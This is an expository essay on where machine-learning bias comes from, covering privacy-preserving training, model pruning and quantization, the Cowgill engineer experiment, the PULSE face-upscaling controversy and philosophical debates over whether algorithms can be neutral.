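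The privacy guarantee in this experiment was fairly loose. Its ε of 6.23 allows one record to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 500. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a similar pattern in data about people. They trained a model to classify faces as male or female, using 29,500 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and training with privacy protection reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned people. It also reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English, when these were rare, than for tweets in standard English.

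Giving the rare group more weight, as in the hiring example, doesn't work here, because the privacy guarantee depends on limiting each record's influence and extra weight would break that limit. Some researchers have suggested that the mistake is reusing settings that suit ordinary training, such as the batch size or the clipping limit. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) by training small networks under as many as 384 combinations of settings for each dataset. Choosing settings specifically for private training often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but it didn't reliably remove the gap, and neither did a modified algorithm that shrinks all gradients by the same proportion.

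The results varied with the dataset and the measure of fairness, so privacy doesn't always hurt the smaller group. Very strict privacy can narrow the gap between groups by making the model inaccurate for everyone.

### Compressing a finished model

Developers often shrink a model after training so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. They may set most of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to zero (pruning), or store each weight with fewer bits (quantization). Overall accuracy often barely changes, so other changes are easy to miss.

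Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested that assumption with a model that judged whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Blond men made up only 0.85 per cent of the training pictures, compared with 14 per cent for blond women. Removing 95 per cent of the weights reduced overall accuracy from 94.7 to 93.4 per cent. These are the approximate error rates before and after pruning:

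| Error | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling somebody blond who isn't | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Missing somebody who is blond | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the error rate rose by 50 per cent for men and 6 per cent for women. They attribute this to the shortage of blond men in the data, but this row concerns men who are not blond, and the data included plenty of them. In the second row the rate rose by 40 per cent for women and only 8 per cent for men, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The evidence is clearer for age, since total errors rose by 36 per cent for older people and 21 per cent for younger ones. Pruning changed how errors were distributed between groups, but it didn't simply make the model worse for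 whichever group was rarer.

Quantization now matters more because people commonly run large language models quantized. Ferrara (2026) points out in *QuantiBias* that it is also an unusually clean test, because it leaves the training data, the objective and the user's question unchanged. Ferrara asked models to continue an article whose opening expressed a stereotype. At full precision, with 16 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6 per cent of its answers and Gemma-4-31B in 63.4 per cent.

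Down to 4 bits per weight, these shares hardly fell. At 2.8 bits and below, they dropped by 25 to 54 percentage points. Some of this was plain malfunction, since the most compressed version of Qwen merely repeated the opening in 53 per cent of its answers. Gemma kept writing at 2.2 bits, but endorsed the stereotype more often. The increase was 17 points according to one of the AI models that Ferrara used to grade the answers, and 5 points according to the other. In this test, then, the more moderate compression did little damage. (The labels on compressed models are a poor guide, though: the versions sold as "3-bit" actually stored at least 4 bits per weight.)

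A model's overall bias score can stay about the same while its individual answers change, because the changes cancel out. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compressed ten smaller models in five ways each and compared individual answers before and after. Up to 21 per cent of answers switched between biased and unbiased, even where the overall score did not change significantly. Bias rose by up to 18.6 per cent against some groups and fell by up to 14.1 per cent against others. Answers that were uncertain before compression were 3 to 11 times as likely to change, and 4-bit versions changed 4 to 6 times as much as 8-bit versions.

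The effect of quantization also depends on the model. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) measured stereotyping in answers to questions that gave too little information to answer. With one 3-bit method, a LLaMA model's bias score rose from 3.8 to 13.0, while a Qwen model's stayed at 2.2. The LLaMA model had deteriorated generally, and its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 63 to 43 per cent. Overall, Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization slightly increased stereotyping and unfairness in generated text but could make it less toxic.

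Nobody can yet predict which groups a given compression will affect, so the most useful remedy is to test the compressed model itself. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) recommends that evaluations record exactly which version they tested and include open-ended writing tasks. Tests that only check whether a model refuses dangerous requests or picks the right multiple-choice answer don't measure whether it still corrects stereotypes.

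### Hooker's argument against blaming only the data

Sara Hooker, who led the study of blond celebrities, argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021) that a model's bias also depends on how developers design it, how long they train it, and whether they compress it or add privacy protections. These choices can change the model's accuracy for small groups even when the data stay the same. Hooker rejects the view, defended by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. She concludes that "some design choices are better than others" and that developers should look for the better ones.

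The second part of the argument is practical. To repair a dataset, developers must know in advance which characteristics will matter and have complete, reliable labels for them. *Bias in the Machine* summarises these two conditions and notes that they seldom hold. Hooker therefore thinks that changing the design may be easier than collecting comprehensive data.

The experiments on privacy and compression support the first part well. The second part is true of some remedies but not others. Fair-Lloyd requires a group label for everyone, as does weighting A and B equally. Hooker and colleagues found one use for compression that needs no such labels. They picked out photographs on which the compressed and uncompressed models usually disagreed. The uncompressed model classified only half of these correctly, compared with about 95 per cent of all the photographs. People could examine this small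 set for signs that the model was failing a particular group, though they would still have to work out which group.

### How much depends on an imbalance

Defenders of the algorithms can fairly reply that none of these procedures refers to a group or includes a preference for one over another. If the hiring example had included 800 people from B and 200 from A, the same algorithm would have chosen Y, which suits B. If half the cooks had been men, the photo classifier would have been right only half the time by always guessing "woman". With 5,851 examples of the digit 8, the private model would presumably have recognised it much better. In most of these cases, the algorithm produces a bias only if the data is already imbalanced.

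This shows that the algorithms are not designed to disadvantage particular people, and it helps explain why the same groups so often fare worse. It also gives developers a good reason to collect more data on missing groups, since that can help those groups without making the model worse for others.

But an imbalance isn't always an error. Group B makes up a fifth of the people in the example because it makes up a fifth of the population the firm draws on. If the firm counted every record from B four times, it would be changing the objective, as with Amsterdam's reweighting. The imbalance alone doesn't determine the outcome, because with the same 800 and 200 people, one objective leads to X and the other to Y. The result depends on the data and the algorithm together, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it.

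Unequal group sizes do not explain all of these effects. Demelius and colleagues cite experiments in which private training widened gaps between groups of equal size, and others in which the larger group lost more because its examples were harder to learn. In the hiring example, with 500 people from each group, the algorithm would choose Y, and the firm would judge B correctly 90 per cent of the time and A only 60 per cent.

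## Attempts to tell the three sources apart

Engineers, algorithms and training data all affect a finished model, but researchers can change one while holding the others fixed. In 2019 a team at Columbia University began such an experiment to measure how much engineers and training data each contribute to bias. In 2020 there was a public quarrel over whether the bias in a program that sharpens blurred faces came from its data or its algorithm. The arguments on both sides help explain why each source's share of the bias is hard to define.

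### Four hundred engineers with the same task

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each build a model to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the sort of biographical facts that appear on a job application. The engineers then applied their models to 20,000 people outside the training data, producing 8.2 million predictions. The people came from an international OECD survey that tests adults' skills, so the researchers could compare each prediction with a real score.

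About four-fifths of the engineers were taking a machine learning course at a university and did the task as graded homework. These students had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31 per cent had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company. The researchers recruited the remaining engineers online. They were freelancers with almost four years' experience.

The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

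| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrepresentative sample | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
| Reminder | Unrepresentative sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Unrepresentative sample | The reminder, and a jargon-free paper on correcting for such samples |

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered the trial under a slightly different title, and there described the unrepresentative sample as a "dataset of convenience" that fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics and was biased against women. They also varied the rewards within each group. Some students needed higher accuracy than others to pass, and some earned more extra credit for the same improvement. The freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses.

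A model can learn a bias from a skewed sample even if every score in the sample is correct. Suppose that, among people with a certain CV, half score 300 and half score 200, and that this is equally true of men and women. If the sample leaves out two-thirds of the high-scoring women, it will contain three low-scoring women for every high-scoring one. The women in it will average 225 and the men 250, so a model trained on it may score women 25 points lower than men with the same CV.

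To detect such deductions, the researchers included pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. In this invented case, a model would predict 250 for the man and 225 for the woman. That gap could come only from the model's use of gender, whereas a gap between the predictions for real men and women might reflect differences in education or work.

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. But about a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers' effort. Those with representative data spent more hours on their models and responded more strongly to the rewards, presumably because an extra hour achieved more. The four-page summary of these findings doesn't give the size of the bias in test points, or what percentage of it came from the training data.

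The reminder improved accuracy, but mainly by reducing the variance of the predictions and not their bias. The usual formula for the average squared error of a prediction shows how this can happen:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the engineers' models underestimate a group of women by 25 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average squared error is 25² + 20² = 1,025. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful and halves the standard deviation to 10, the error falls to 725. The predictions are more accurate but still 25 points too low on average.

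Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The guidance may not explain the success of those who understood it. The researchers chose at random who received it, but they could not choose who understood it, and those engineers may have been better at the task anyway.

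### Who wrote the code

The researchers also gave the engineers an implicit association test, which measures how readily people connect each gender with careers. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low implicit bias scores wrote less biased code.

This counts against the simple theory that programmers pass their prejudices on to their models, though more strongly for gender than for race. Women made up 29 per cent of the engineers, but only about 5 per cent, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino. That is about five in each of the four groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference by race.

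The engineers' gender did matter in another way. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to be correlated than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair improved accuracy more. Suppose each engineer's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the correlation between two engineers' errors is 0.6, the errors of their averaged predictions have a standard deviation of 8.9 points. With no correlation, it is 7.1. But if both engineers underestimate women by 25 points, so does their average. A mixed team can therefore make better predictions even if its members are no less biased than other engineers.

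The technology news site VentureBeat first misread this result and later corrected its article and headline. The article's web address still contains the claim that white men are the worst at reducing AI bias, which the experiment did not find.

### What the experiment could not separate

In a report on a talk that Cowgill gave, Klein (2020), in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, writes that more of the bias came from the data but that programmers mattered too, because data, effort and incentives reinforce one another. That makes it difficult to give each a percentage. The following invented numbers show by how many points a model underestimates women:

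| | Usual effort | Extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | 20 | 19 |
| Representative data | 12 | 8 |

Suppose an engineer receives better data and works harder as a result, and the bias falls by 12 points, from 20 to 8. If we change the data first, the data account for 8 points and effort for 4, which is a third, as in the experiment. If we change the effort first, effort accounts for 1 point and the data for 11. The data's share is 67 per cent in one order and 92 per cent in the other. Since it is more than half either way, it can be sound to conclude that the fall is "mostly" due to the data, even though the exact percentage depends on the order.

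The result also depends on how skewed the researchers made the sample. If they had left out fewer women, the data would have caused less bias, while the differences between engineers might have stayed the same. The experiment tested only one realistic kind of unrepresentative sample, so it can't show what proportion of the bias in the world's models comes from data.

In this experiment, "biased programmers" could only mean people who wrote different code for the same assignment. The researchers had already chosen the question, and the label was a real test result. These engineers therefore could not make the kind of mistake made by the health tool's makers, who chose cost as the label, or by Robodebt's designers, who chose a false rule. The researchers also did not vary the learning algorithm, so the study does not show how much of the bias comes from the algorithm.

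The homework setting gave the students good reason to try hard and let the researchers give hundreds of people the same task, though they had to guard against copying between groups. Unlike much commercial work, the grading rewarded accuracy on a representative population, so a student whose model underestimated women would lose marks. A company that tests its model on the same skewed records it trained on may see no loss of accuracy, and its engineers would have less reason to look for the problem.

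Cowgill and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results may be specific to this setting, and say their study should not be the final word. Cowgill's CV from May (Cowgill, 2026) lists the version published in the proceedings of a 2020 conference, but no later journal article.

### The program that turned Obama white

The other dispute concerned PULSE, a method for turning a small, blurred picture of a face into a large, sharp one. At 32-fold enlargement, each pixel of the original becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. The original doesn't contain enough information to determine them, because many different faces would look the same once blurred.

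*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) explains why earlier methods of sharpening blurred photographs of faces gave poor results. Those methods usually learned from pairs of blurred and sharp photographs, and minimised the squared difference between the sharp photograph and their output. If several faces fit the blurred picture, the output with the lowest expected error is a pixel-by-pixel weighted average of them, which has smooth patches where hair or skin texture should be.

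PULSE looks for one realistic face that fits. It relies on StyleGAN, an existing program that has learned from photographs to generate realistic faces. A list of numbers, *z*, determines which face StyleGAN draws. The search has four steps:

1. Start with some list *z* and have StyleGAN draw the face *G*(*z*).
2. Shrink that face to the size of the blurred picture.
3. Measure the difference between the two small pictures.
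4. Adjust *z* to reduce the difference, then draw again.

In symbols, PULSE minimises

‖*DS*(*G*(*z*)) − *I*‖,

where *I* is the blurred picture and *DS* is the shrinking step. Menon and colleagues also confine *z* to a region in which StyleGAN's faces look realistic. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, the program repeats the cycle 100 times. The result is an invented person whose blurred picture would match the original. The paper itself shows visibly different faces that all shrink to the same small picture.

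In June 2020 a Twitter user gave PULSE a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face. Other people soon found similar cases. VentureBeat reported that the program gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair and made Muhammad Ali white. PULSE's creators agreed that it produced white faces much more often than others. They thought the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training photographs but did not rule out other causes, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020).

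Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, was more definite, writing in tweets reproduced by The Gradient that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He argued that PULSE made everyone look white because StyleGAN had learned from mainly white faces, and that exactly the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African.

The Senegalese example is a good argument that the data determine which group the program favours. It doesn't show that the data are the whole cause. A collection of mostly white faces might explain why most of the results are white, but LeCun was explaining why *everyone* looked white, so there must be another cause as well.

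Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team for AI ethics and had helped to write *Gender Shades*, replied that "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias". Gebru pointed LeCun to a tutorial she had just given with a colleague, whose message was that fairness is also about society, and that engineers and scientists could not avoid that fact. She was also angry that leading researchers kept ignoring what people from marginalised groups had told them. LeCun answered in a thread of 17 tweets that he had never said data were the only cause. He listed five:

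1. the data, including how people collect and format them
2. the features
3. the architecture of the model, meaning the form of the rule it can learn
4. the objective function
5. the way people deploy the system

The two disagreed less about this list than their quarrel suggests. LeCun still held that the bias in PULSE clearly came from the data, and that data had become the main source of bias in most modern systems. A few years earlier, engineers had designed features by hand and could build their own assumptions into them. Neural networks now learned features from raw images, so bias was most likely to enter through the data.

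The change LeCun described was real, but it doesn't remove the engineers' influence. The computer scientist Charles Isbell replied that if a model learns its own features, its designers can pass on what they know about the subject only by finding perfect data. LeCun also said that choosing one standard type of model over another would not favour particular people. This is true in the sense that none of these types refers to a group, but the experiments on privacy and compression found that technical choices can shift errors between groups even when the data stay the same.

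The five causes on LeCun's list are places where bias can arise, but Gebru was also concerned with who should be held responsible for it. Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI accountability, shared that concern and told The Verge that failing to test the program on people of colour was astounding negligence. LeCun could be right about StyleGAN's photographs and still not have addressed this complaint.

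### The likeliest face and a random face

Evidence about the algorithm's role came from Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI. He used the same StyleGAN model and blurred picture of Obama, but started the search from different random points. This produced more varied faces, including more that were not white. StyleGAN could evidently draw non-white faces despite its training data, but PULSE's default search had not found them.

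A few faces from one photograph are weak evidence, and Klingemann told The Verge that nobody can really judge an algorithm from so few. To see the general effect more clearly, suppose that photographs of 100 people, 80 from the majority and 20 from a minority, look the same once blurred. The program has learned these proportions correctly. It can always choose the most likely group, or it can choose at random, with an 80 per cent chance of picking the majority and a 20 per cent chance of picking the minority.

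| Method | Results with a majority face | Right for the majority | Right for the minority | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the likeliest | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Choose at random, in proportion | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68% |

Always choosing the likeliest removes the minority from the results even though the data are correct, much as the photo classifier called too many cooks women. Random choice restores the proportions, but 16 of the 20 people from the minority still receive a majority face. It would be a strange way to identify anybody. It makes more sense if the aim is to show which faces are possible. (PULSE doesn't calculate these probabilities. It accepts whichever face its search arrives at, so the table simplifies what it does.)

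Suppose the training data in this example is also biased, so that the program estimates the proportion of majority faces at 80 per cent when the true figure is 60. If the program still chooses the most likely face, correcting the data changes nothing, because 60 per cent is still a majority and every result is still a majority face. Switching to random choice without correcting the data lowers the share of majority faces in the results from 100 to 80 per cent, and correcting the data as well lowers it to 60. The data correction therefore lowers the share by 20 percentage points if it is made after the switch, but has no effect if it is made first.

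*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal et al., 2021) compared PULSE with posterior sampling, which picks an image at random in proportion to how probable it is, given the blurred one. In one test on pictures of cats and dogs, PULSE got almost all the cats wrong and only a few of the dogs. In another, it got almost all the dogs wrong and none of the cats. Posterior sampling spread its errors fairly evenly in both. When the researchers reduced the pictures to a single pixel, which contains almost no information, posterior sampling guessed at random while PULSE still favored the majority.

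Their theoretical result concerns a standard they call conditional proportional representation. Roughly, if a blurred picture has a 20 per cent chance of showing someone from a given group, the reconstruction should have the same chance of showing someone from that group. They proved that posterior sampling can meet this standard, and that no other algorithm can without information about the groups. This is useful for faces, since people disagree about where one racial group ends and another begins. But the guarantee depends on accurate probabilities, so if the program has learned from a collection with far too few Black faces, sampling will reproduce the shortage. PULSE's bias probably came from both StyleGAN's photographs and the search, but neither Klingemann's faces nor the cats and dogs show how much each contributed to the original program's bias.

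### Average and median

Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, tweeted a thought experiment meant to show the algorithm's influence. El Mhamdi said that if the system were trained on the whole American population with a loss based on average error (L2), almost everyone would look white, but with a loss based on median error (L1), more people might look Black.

The L2 loss squares each error, and the L1 loss takes its absolute size. To test the example in its simplest form, suppose a trait has only two values, 0 for the majority and 1 for a minority, and a blurred picture leaves an 80 per cent chance of 0. If the program outputs *c*, a number from 0 to 1, its expected losses are

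L2: 0.8*c*² + 0.2(1 − *c*)²

L1: 0.8*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*) = 0.2 + 0.6*c*.

| Output *c* | Expected L2 loss | Expected L1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the majority's value) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 (the minority's value) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The L2 loss is lowest at 0.2, the average. The L1 loss is lowest at 0, the median, because more than half the probability lies there. So for a trait with two values, L1 gives exactly the majority's value, while L2 moves a fifth of the way towards the minority's. This is the reverse of what El Mhamdi suggested. Real skin tones vary continuously, and their median can lie on either side of their average, so the tweet could be right for some populations, but it gives no general reason to expect L1 to help a minority.

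PULSE also didn't train on pairs of faces with either loss. Its creators explain that its search compares only the shrunken pictures. Still, the table supports El Mhamdi's broader claim that bias can come from algorithmic choices, because the data are the same in both columns and changing the formula for error changes the best answer.

### One repair with two names

As a remedy, LeCun proposed to "equalize the frequencies" of the categories during training, so that the network would have to learn from all of them. Another participant, Alex Rubinsteyn, objected that this was also an algorithmic choice. The remedy can reasonably be described as a change to either the data or the algorithm, as a little algebra shows.

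Take the hiring firm's records of 800 people from group A and 200 from group B. A learning algorithm normally looks for the rule *f* with the lowest total loss. An engineer who wants the groups to count equally can rewrite the objective function to give each record from B a weight of 4:

total loss = sum over A of *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + 4 × sum over B of *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*).

A colleague leaves the objective alone and copies each of B's records until the file contains it four times. The file now has 800 rows from A and 800 from B. Every record from B contributes its loss four times, so the sum over B's rows is

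*J* + *J* + *J* + *J* = 4*J*

for each original record. The two totals are identical for every possible rule, so the same rule has the lowest total. In the earlier example, both engineers would end up with rule Y instead of rule X. One of them has changed the algorithm and the other has changed the data, yet nobody could tell from the finished model which of them built it.

If the repair cannot be definitely placed in the algorithm or the data, the fault it corrected cannot be either. The first engineer would say that the old objective gave B too little weight, and the second that the old file contained too few rows from B. Any percentage of the bias assigned to each source would depend on which description one started with.

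Weighting a record can give different results from copying it. Many learning algorithms work through the records in small random batches, and may train differently on one record with four times the weight than on four copies of it. Also, if the colleague copies records before setting some aside for testing, the same person may appear in both the training and the test data, which would make the model look better than it is.

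The equivalence doesn't hold for every repair. Copying B's 200 records adds no information, and if one of them contains a mistake, the mistake counts four times. Collecting records of 600 more people from B would give the learning algorithm new examples, which no change of weights could supply. If managers have underrated everyone in B, heavier weights only make the model reproduce those ratings more faithfully. It is therefore sensible to blame the data when labels are false or when photographs of some faces are missing.

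Kareem Carr, who also joined the argument on Twitter, called it dumb because people could adjust both the data and the algorithms to reduce racial bias. That is a good reason to start fixing a model before everyone agrees on what to blame. But an engineer who knows only that both can help still doesn't know which change to make, or how far to take it.

Engineers have little theory to guide them when they adjust training data to reduce bias. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research into how models develop during training, describes resampling and reweighting as trial and error. Engineers can measure a finished model's bias and then try a correction, but they can't work out in advance which changes to the training data would produce the behaviour they want.

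## Whether an algorithm can be neutral

Many people believe that an algorithm can't be biased because it is only mathematics. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, cites a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 40 per cent of respondents thought computer programs could make decisions without human bias, while 58 per cent thought programs would always reflect it.

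### O'Neil, Watney and the hammer

O'Neil sides with the 58 per cent. In her 2017 essay, she wrote that there is "no such thing as a morally neutral algorithm", because people put ethical judgements into the objective function. Her main example was the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases in the child protection model. She thought every algorithm had an ethical dilemma at its heart, though some were much easier to resolve than others.

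In his reply, Watney asked whether a checkers-playing program raises a moral debate, and whether anyone needs to regulate matrix multiplication. He argued that algorithms "in the abstract" are morally neutral, like a hammer, and that any moral weight comes from what people do with them. Someone wrongly imprisoned suffers the same wrong whether a person or a program made the mistake.

The two were partly talking about different things. O'Neil's definition of an algorithm covers only systems trained on historical data, so it excludes matrix multiplication. A checkers program that learned from past games fits her definition, but it is hard to find an ethical dilemma in it, so "every algorithm" was an exaggeration. But O'Neil was mostly writing about models that score people, and we can learn little about those from a checkers program.

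The hammer is also a poor comparison for a trained model. Fazelpour and Danks point out that developers almost always optimise an algorithm for some measure of success, so it favours whatever that measure counts. An automatic soap dispenser, which Stinson mentions in another context, is a closer comparison. It detects a hand by the light the hand reflects, so it can fail to dispense soap to people with dark skin even when they use it exactly as its makers intended.

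### "Neutral but unaccountable"

Someone who accepts Watney's view of the mathematics can still object to how institutions use it, and say that algorithms are neutral but unaccountable. Watney comes closer to this position than O'Neil, who denies that algorithms are neutral. He wants every algorithm that helps to deprive people of their civil rights to be open source, so that outsiders can check its data and weights. His example is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison, partly because commercial software had rated him high risk. Loomis asked to examine the algorithm, and the state's Supreme Court refused.

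The best case for this view begins with the fact that the same code can help people in one setting and hurt them in another, as with the university's predictions of student success. If the harm depends on how the code is used, the person or institution that chose that use should have to justify it. Calling the algorithm biased may even help them avoid doing so. Stanford Hospital's first round of vaccinations included senior staff who had no contact with patients but left out junior doctors who worked directly with COVID-19 patients. According to Stinson, the hospital's trustees blamed "the algorithm".

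Stinson draws the opposite lesson from the same case, and thinks the greatest danger is that people will exploit an illusion of neutrality. Both dangers are real, because an institution can claim that its decision must be fair since a formula made it, or that the formula was unfair and none of its staff were to blame. Calling algorithms neutral rules out blaming the formula but makes it easier to claim that the decision was fair, so concern for accountability gives us little reason to call them neutral.

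### A rule and its task

Stinson distinguishes three meanings of "algorithm", and the question of neutrality is open for only the middle one, a set of rules for a particular task. One example is alphabetical order, which kept Toronto pupils with surnames late in the alphabet waiting for teachers. Stinson compares this with supervising a university mathematics exam in the hall for the last part of the alphabet. About 80 students there had surnames beginning with Z, and all but one of them were Asian. The rule had again sorted people by race, but nobody was worse off because this hall had the same lighting, desks and paper as the others.

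Watney could accept all this and say that the rule was neutral and the school boards misused it. Whether the task is part of the algorithm is partly a matter of definition, but better data would not have fixed the problem, since the names were accurate. As Stinson notes, fixing the data would have meant giving children new surnames. Drawing the classes by lot would have given every child the same chance of waiting, without changing any records. Some children would still have lost two weeks of school because there were too few teachers, but not because of their surnames. It therefore makes sense to locate this bias in the rule.

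Who is responsible for a bias is a separate question from where the bias is located. YouTube, for example, designed its recommendation system to maximise engagement, such as clicks and viewing time. Critics blame that choice for leading viewers to ever more radical videos. Stinson finds no evidence that the developers expected this, but cites evidence that the company was slow to act once it knew. The company became more responsible for the bias over time, even though the bias was in the algorithm's design throughout.

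### The A-level grades of 2020

In Britain, A-level exams largely decide who gets into which university. When the pandemic prevented the exams in 2020, schools estimated each pupil's grades and ranked the pupils within each grade. Exam boards then used an algorithm to bring the estimates into line with past results. It lowered around 40 per cent of A-level grades, as Schools Week (2020) reported. Pupils protested for days, some of them shouting the slogan that became the title of Stinson's paper. On 17 August, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the authorities decided to give every pupil the higher of the two grades. (Ofqual is England's exam regulator.)

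Stinson's main criticism is that a pupil's grade depended too much on the school's past results. In a simplified example, 10 per cent of a school's past pupils earned an A, 40 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C, and 10 per cent failed. In a new class of 20, the two top-ranked pupils therefore get an A, the next eight a B, the next eight a C, and the last two fail, even if they would have passed the exam. Nobody can get the highest grade, A*, because nobody at the school has earned one before.

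Stinson blames the model for following each school's past results too closely, when a grade was supposed to reflect individual achievement. Stinson doesn't blame the data, which included every school's results, and exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' estimates. Stinson doesn't object to the general design either, since using a school's record to correct its estimates is reasonable if its staff and marking habits change little. But one could equally call the model's fault a design fault, because somebody decided how closely the grades should follow past results. Stinson admits that people could quibble over the word "model".

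Stinson also reports that grades rose on average at private schools and fell at state schools in poor areas. A rule about small classes partly explains this. Tes reported that subjects with five or fewer entries at a school kept their teachers' grades, and that those with up to 15 had the teachers' grades taken into account. Channel 4 explains that reliable patterns are hard to find in such small numbers. But teachers at all types of school had been more generous than the algorithm, so pupils in small classes gained. Suppose teachers everywhere give half their pupils an A when past results suggest a third. The algorithm cuts the As in a class of 30 from 15 to 10, while a class of four keeps both of its As. Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* describes an analysis showing that private schools had far more subjects with few entries, such as music and modern languages.

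The rule didn't mention private schools, but it favoured pupils whose parents could pay for small classes. There was a sound statistical reason for the rule, since a small class provides too little data for reliable statistics. O'Neil had complained that Washington's school district ignored this problem when it scored teachers on classes of 25 or 30.

The evidence on poorer pupils is less clear than the protests suggested. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that the adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups overall. The algorithm lowered grades more for better-off pupils at A and A*, and more for poorer pupils at lower grades. Ofqual was defending its own system, but its figures could be correct even if private schools gained, since comparing pupils by income is different from comparing them by type of school. An exceptional pupil at a school with poor results could still lose a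 university place, even if the average adjustment was identical for rich and poor.

### Neutral with respect to an aim

*Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) defines neutrality more precisely than O'Neil or Watney does. An algorithmic system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no part in its results. A search engine, for example, aims to show relevant pages, so it isn't neutral if its owner's profits affect the ranking. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over competitors. One competitor was Foundem, a small comparison site whose ranking had dropped from the top three to the 70s after Google changed its algorithm in 2006.

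By this standard, a hiring model is neutral only if it ranks applicants purely by how well qualified they are. Phillips-Brown argues that this is impossible, because being qualified has several parts and the aim does not determine how to weigh them. Suppose Carla scores 8 for skill and 5 for reliability, while Dev scores 6 and 8. If skill counts double, Carla wins 21 to 20. If the two count equally, Dev wins 14 to 13. The firm needs a further reason to choose one weighting over the other.

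A firm might reply that the job determines the weights. Phillips-Brown accepts that the purpose sometimes determines them, as when someone searches for one particular fact, but says it doesn't when a curious child types in "hurricanes". Hiring probably lies between these cases. A firm may know that reliability matters more for a night watchman than for a designer, but it is unlikely to know exactly how much more.

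Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that has room to interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws one of the six names, the chance that it interviews a Democrat is one in three. If it draws a party first and then a candidate from that party, the chance is one in two, but each Democrat is twice as likely to be chosen as each Republican. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both.

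Phillips-Brown doesn't conclude that every algorithm is unfair. A search engine that blocks child pornography rightly puts another value ahead of relevance. Google put its own profit ahead of relevance, and the EU punished it. The useful questions are which values besides relevance affect the results, and whether they only decide between equally good answers or override better ones.

The firm can still be neutral in a more modest sense, by making sure that nobody's views about race influence the weights. But if those weights happen to put one group at a disadvantage, and other weights would have been just as reasonable, that group still has grounds for complaint.

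### Could a perfect engineer avoid values?

Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no interest in profit or status could build a value-free algorithm. This is a more demanding question than whether real engineers let their values affect their work.

Past cases never settle what will happen in new ones. Many different rules fit any finite set of records, so an engineer must prefer some rules to others for reasons that aren't in the data. Defenders of value-free science say these reasons should only be epistemic, meaning ones that help us find the truth, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency with other knowledge. Johnson uses two arguments from the philosophy of science against this view.

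Helen Longino argues that we can't cleanly separate epistemic values from social ones. Johnson illustrates this with the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 at the same dose for men and women. Researchers had assumed a single standard body, which was male, because this made for a simpler theory. Twenty years later, other researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many were unfit to drive the next morning. The case shows that a preference for simplicity can hide the neglect of a group. It is weaker evidence that truth and politics are inseparable, because the single dose was also a factual mistake that better trials would have revealed.

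The other argument, from Richard Rudner, is that how sure we need to be before accepting a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. Johnson applies this to a program that recognises human shapes. If the program switches on the lights in an office, 75 per cent accuracy is a nuisance but acceptable. In a self-driving car, it has to be nearly perfect. The engineer can't determine from the pictures how accurate the program needs to be.

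One reply is that the engineer should only report probabilities and let someone else decide what to do. The child protection example gives this reply some support, because the model's estimates stayed the same whichever calls the agency chose to investigate. Rudner answered that stating a probability already means accepting the claim that it is correct. Johnson grants the first reply for the sake of argument, but points out that most programs go on to classify cases or make decisions. A self-driving car that estimates a 60 per cent chance of a pedestrian, for example, still has to decide whether to brake. Somebody also has to choose which outcome the probability refers to, such as an arrest or a crime.

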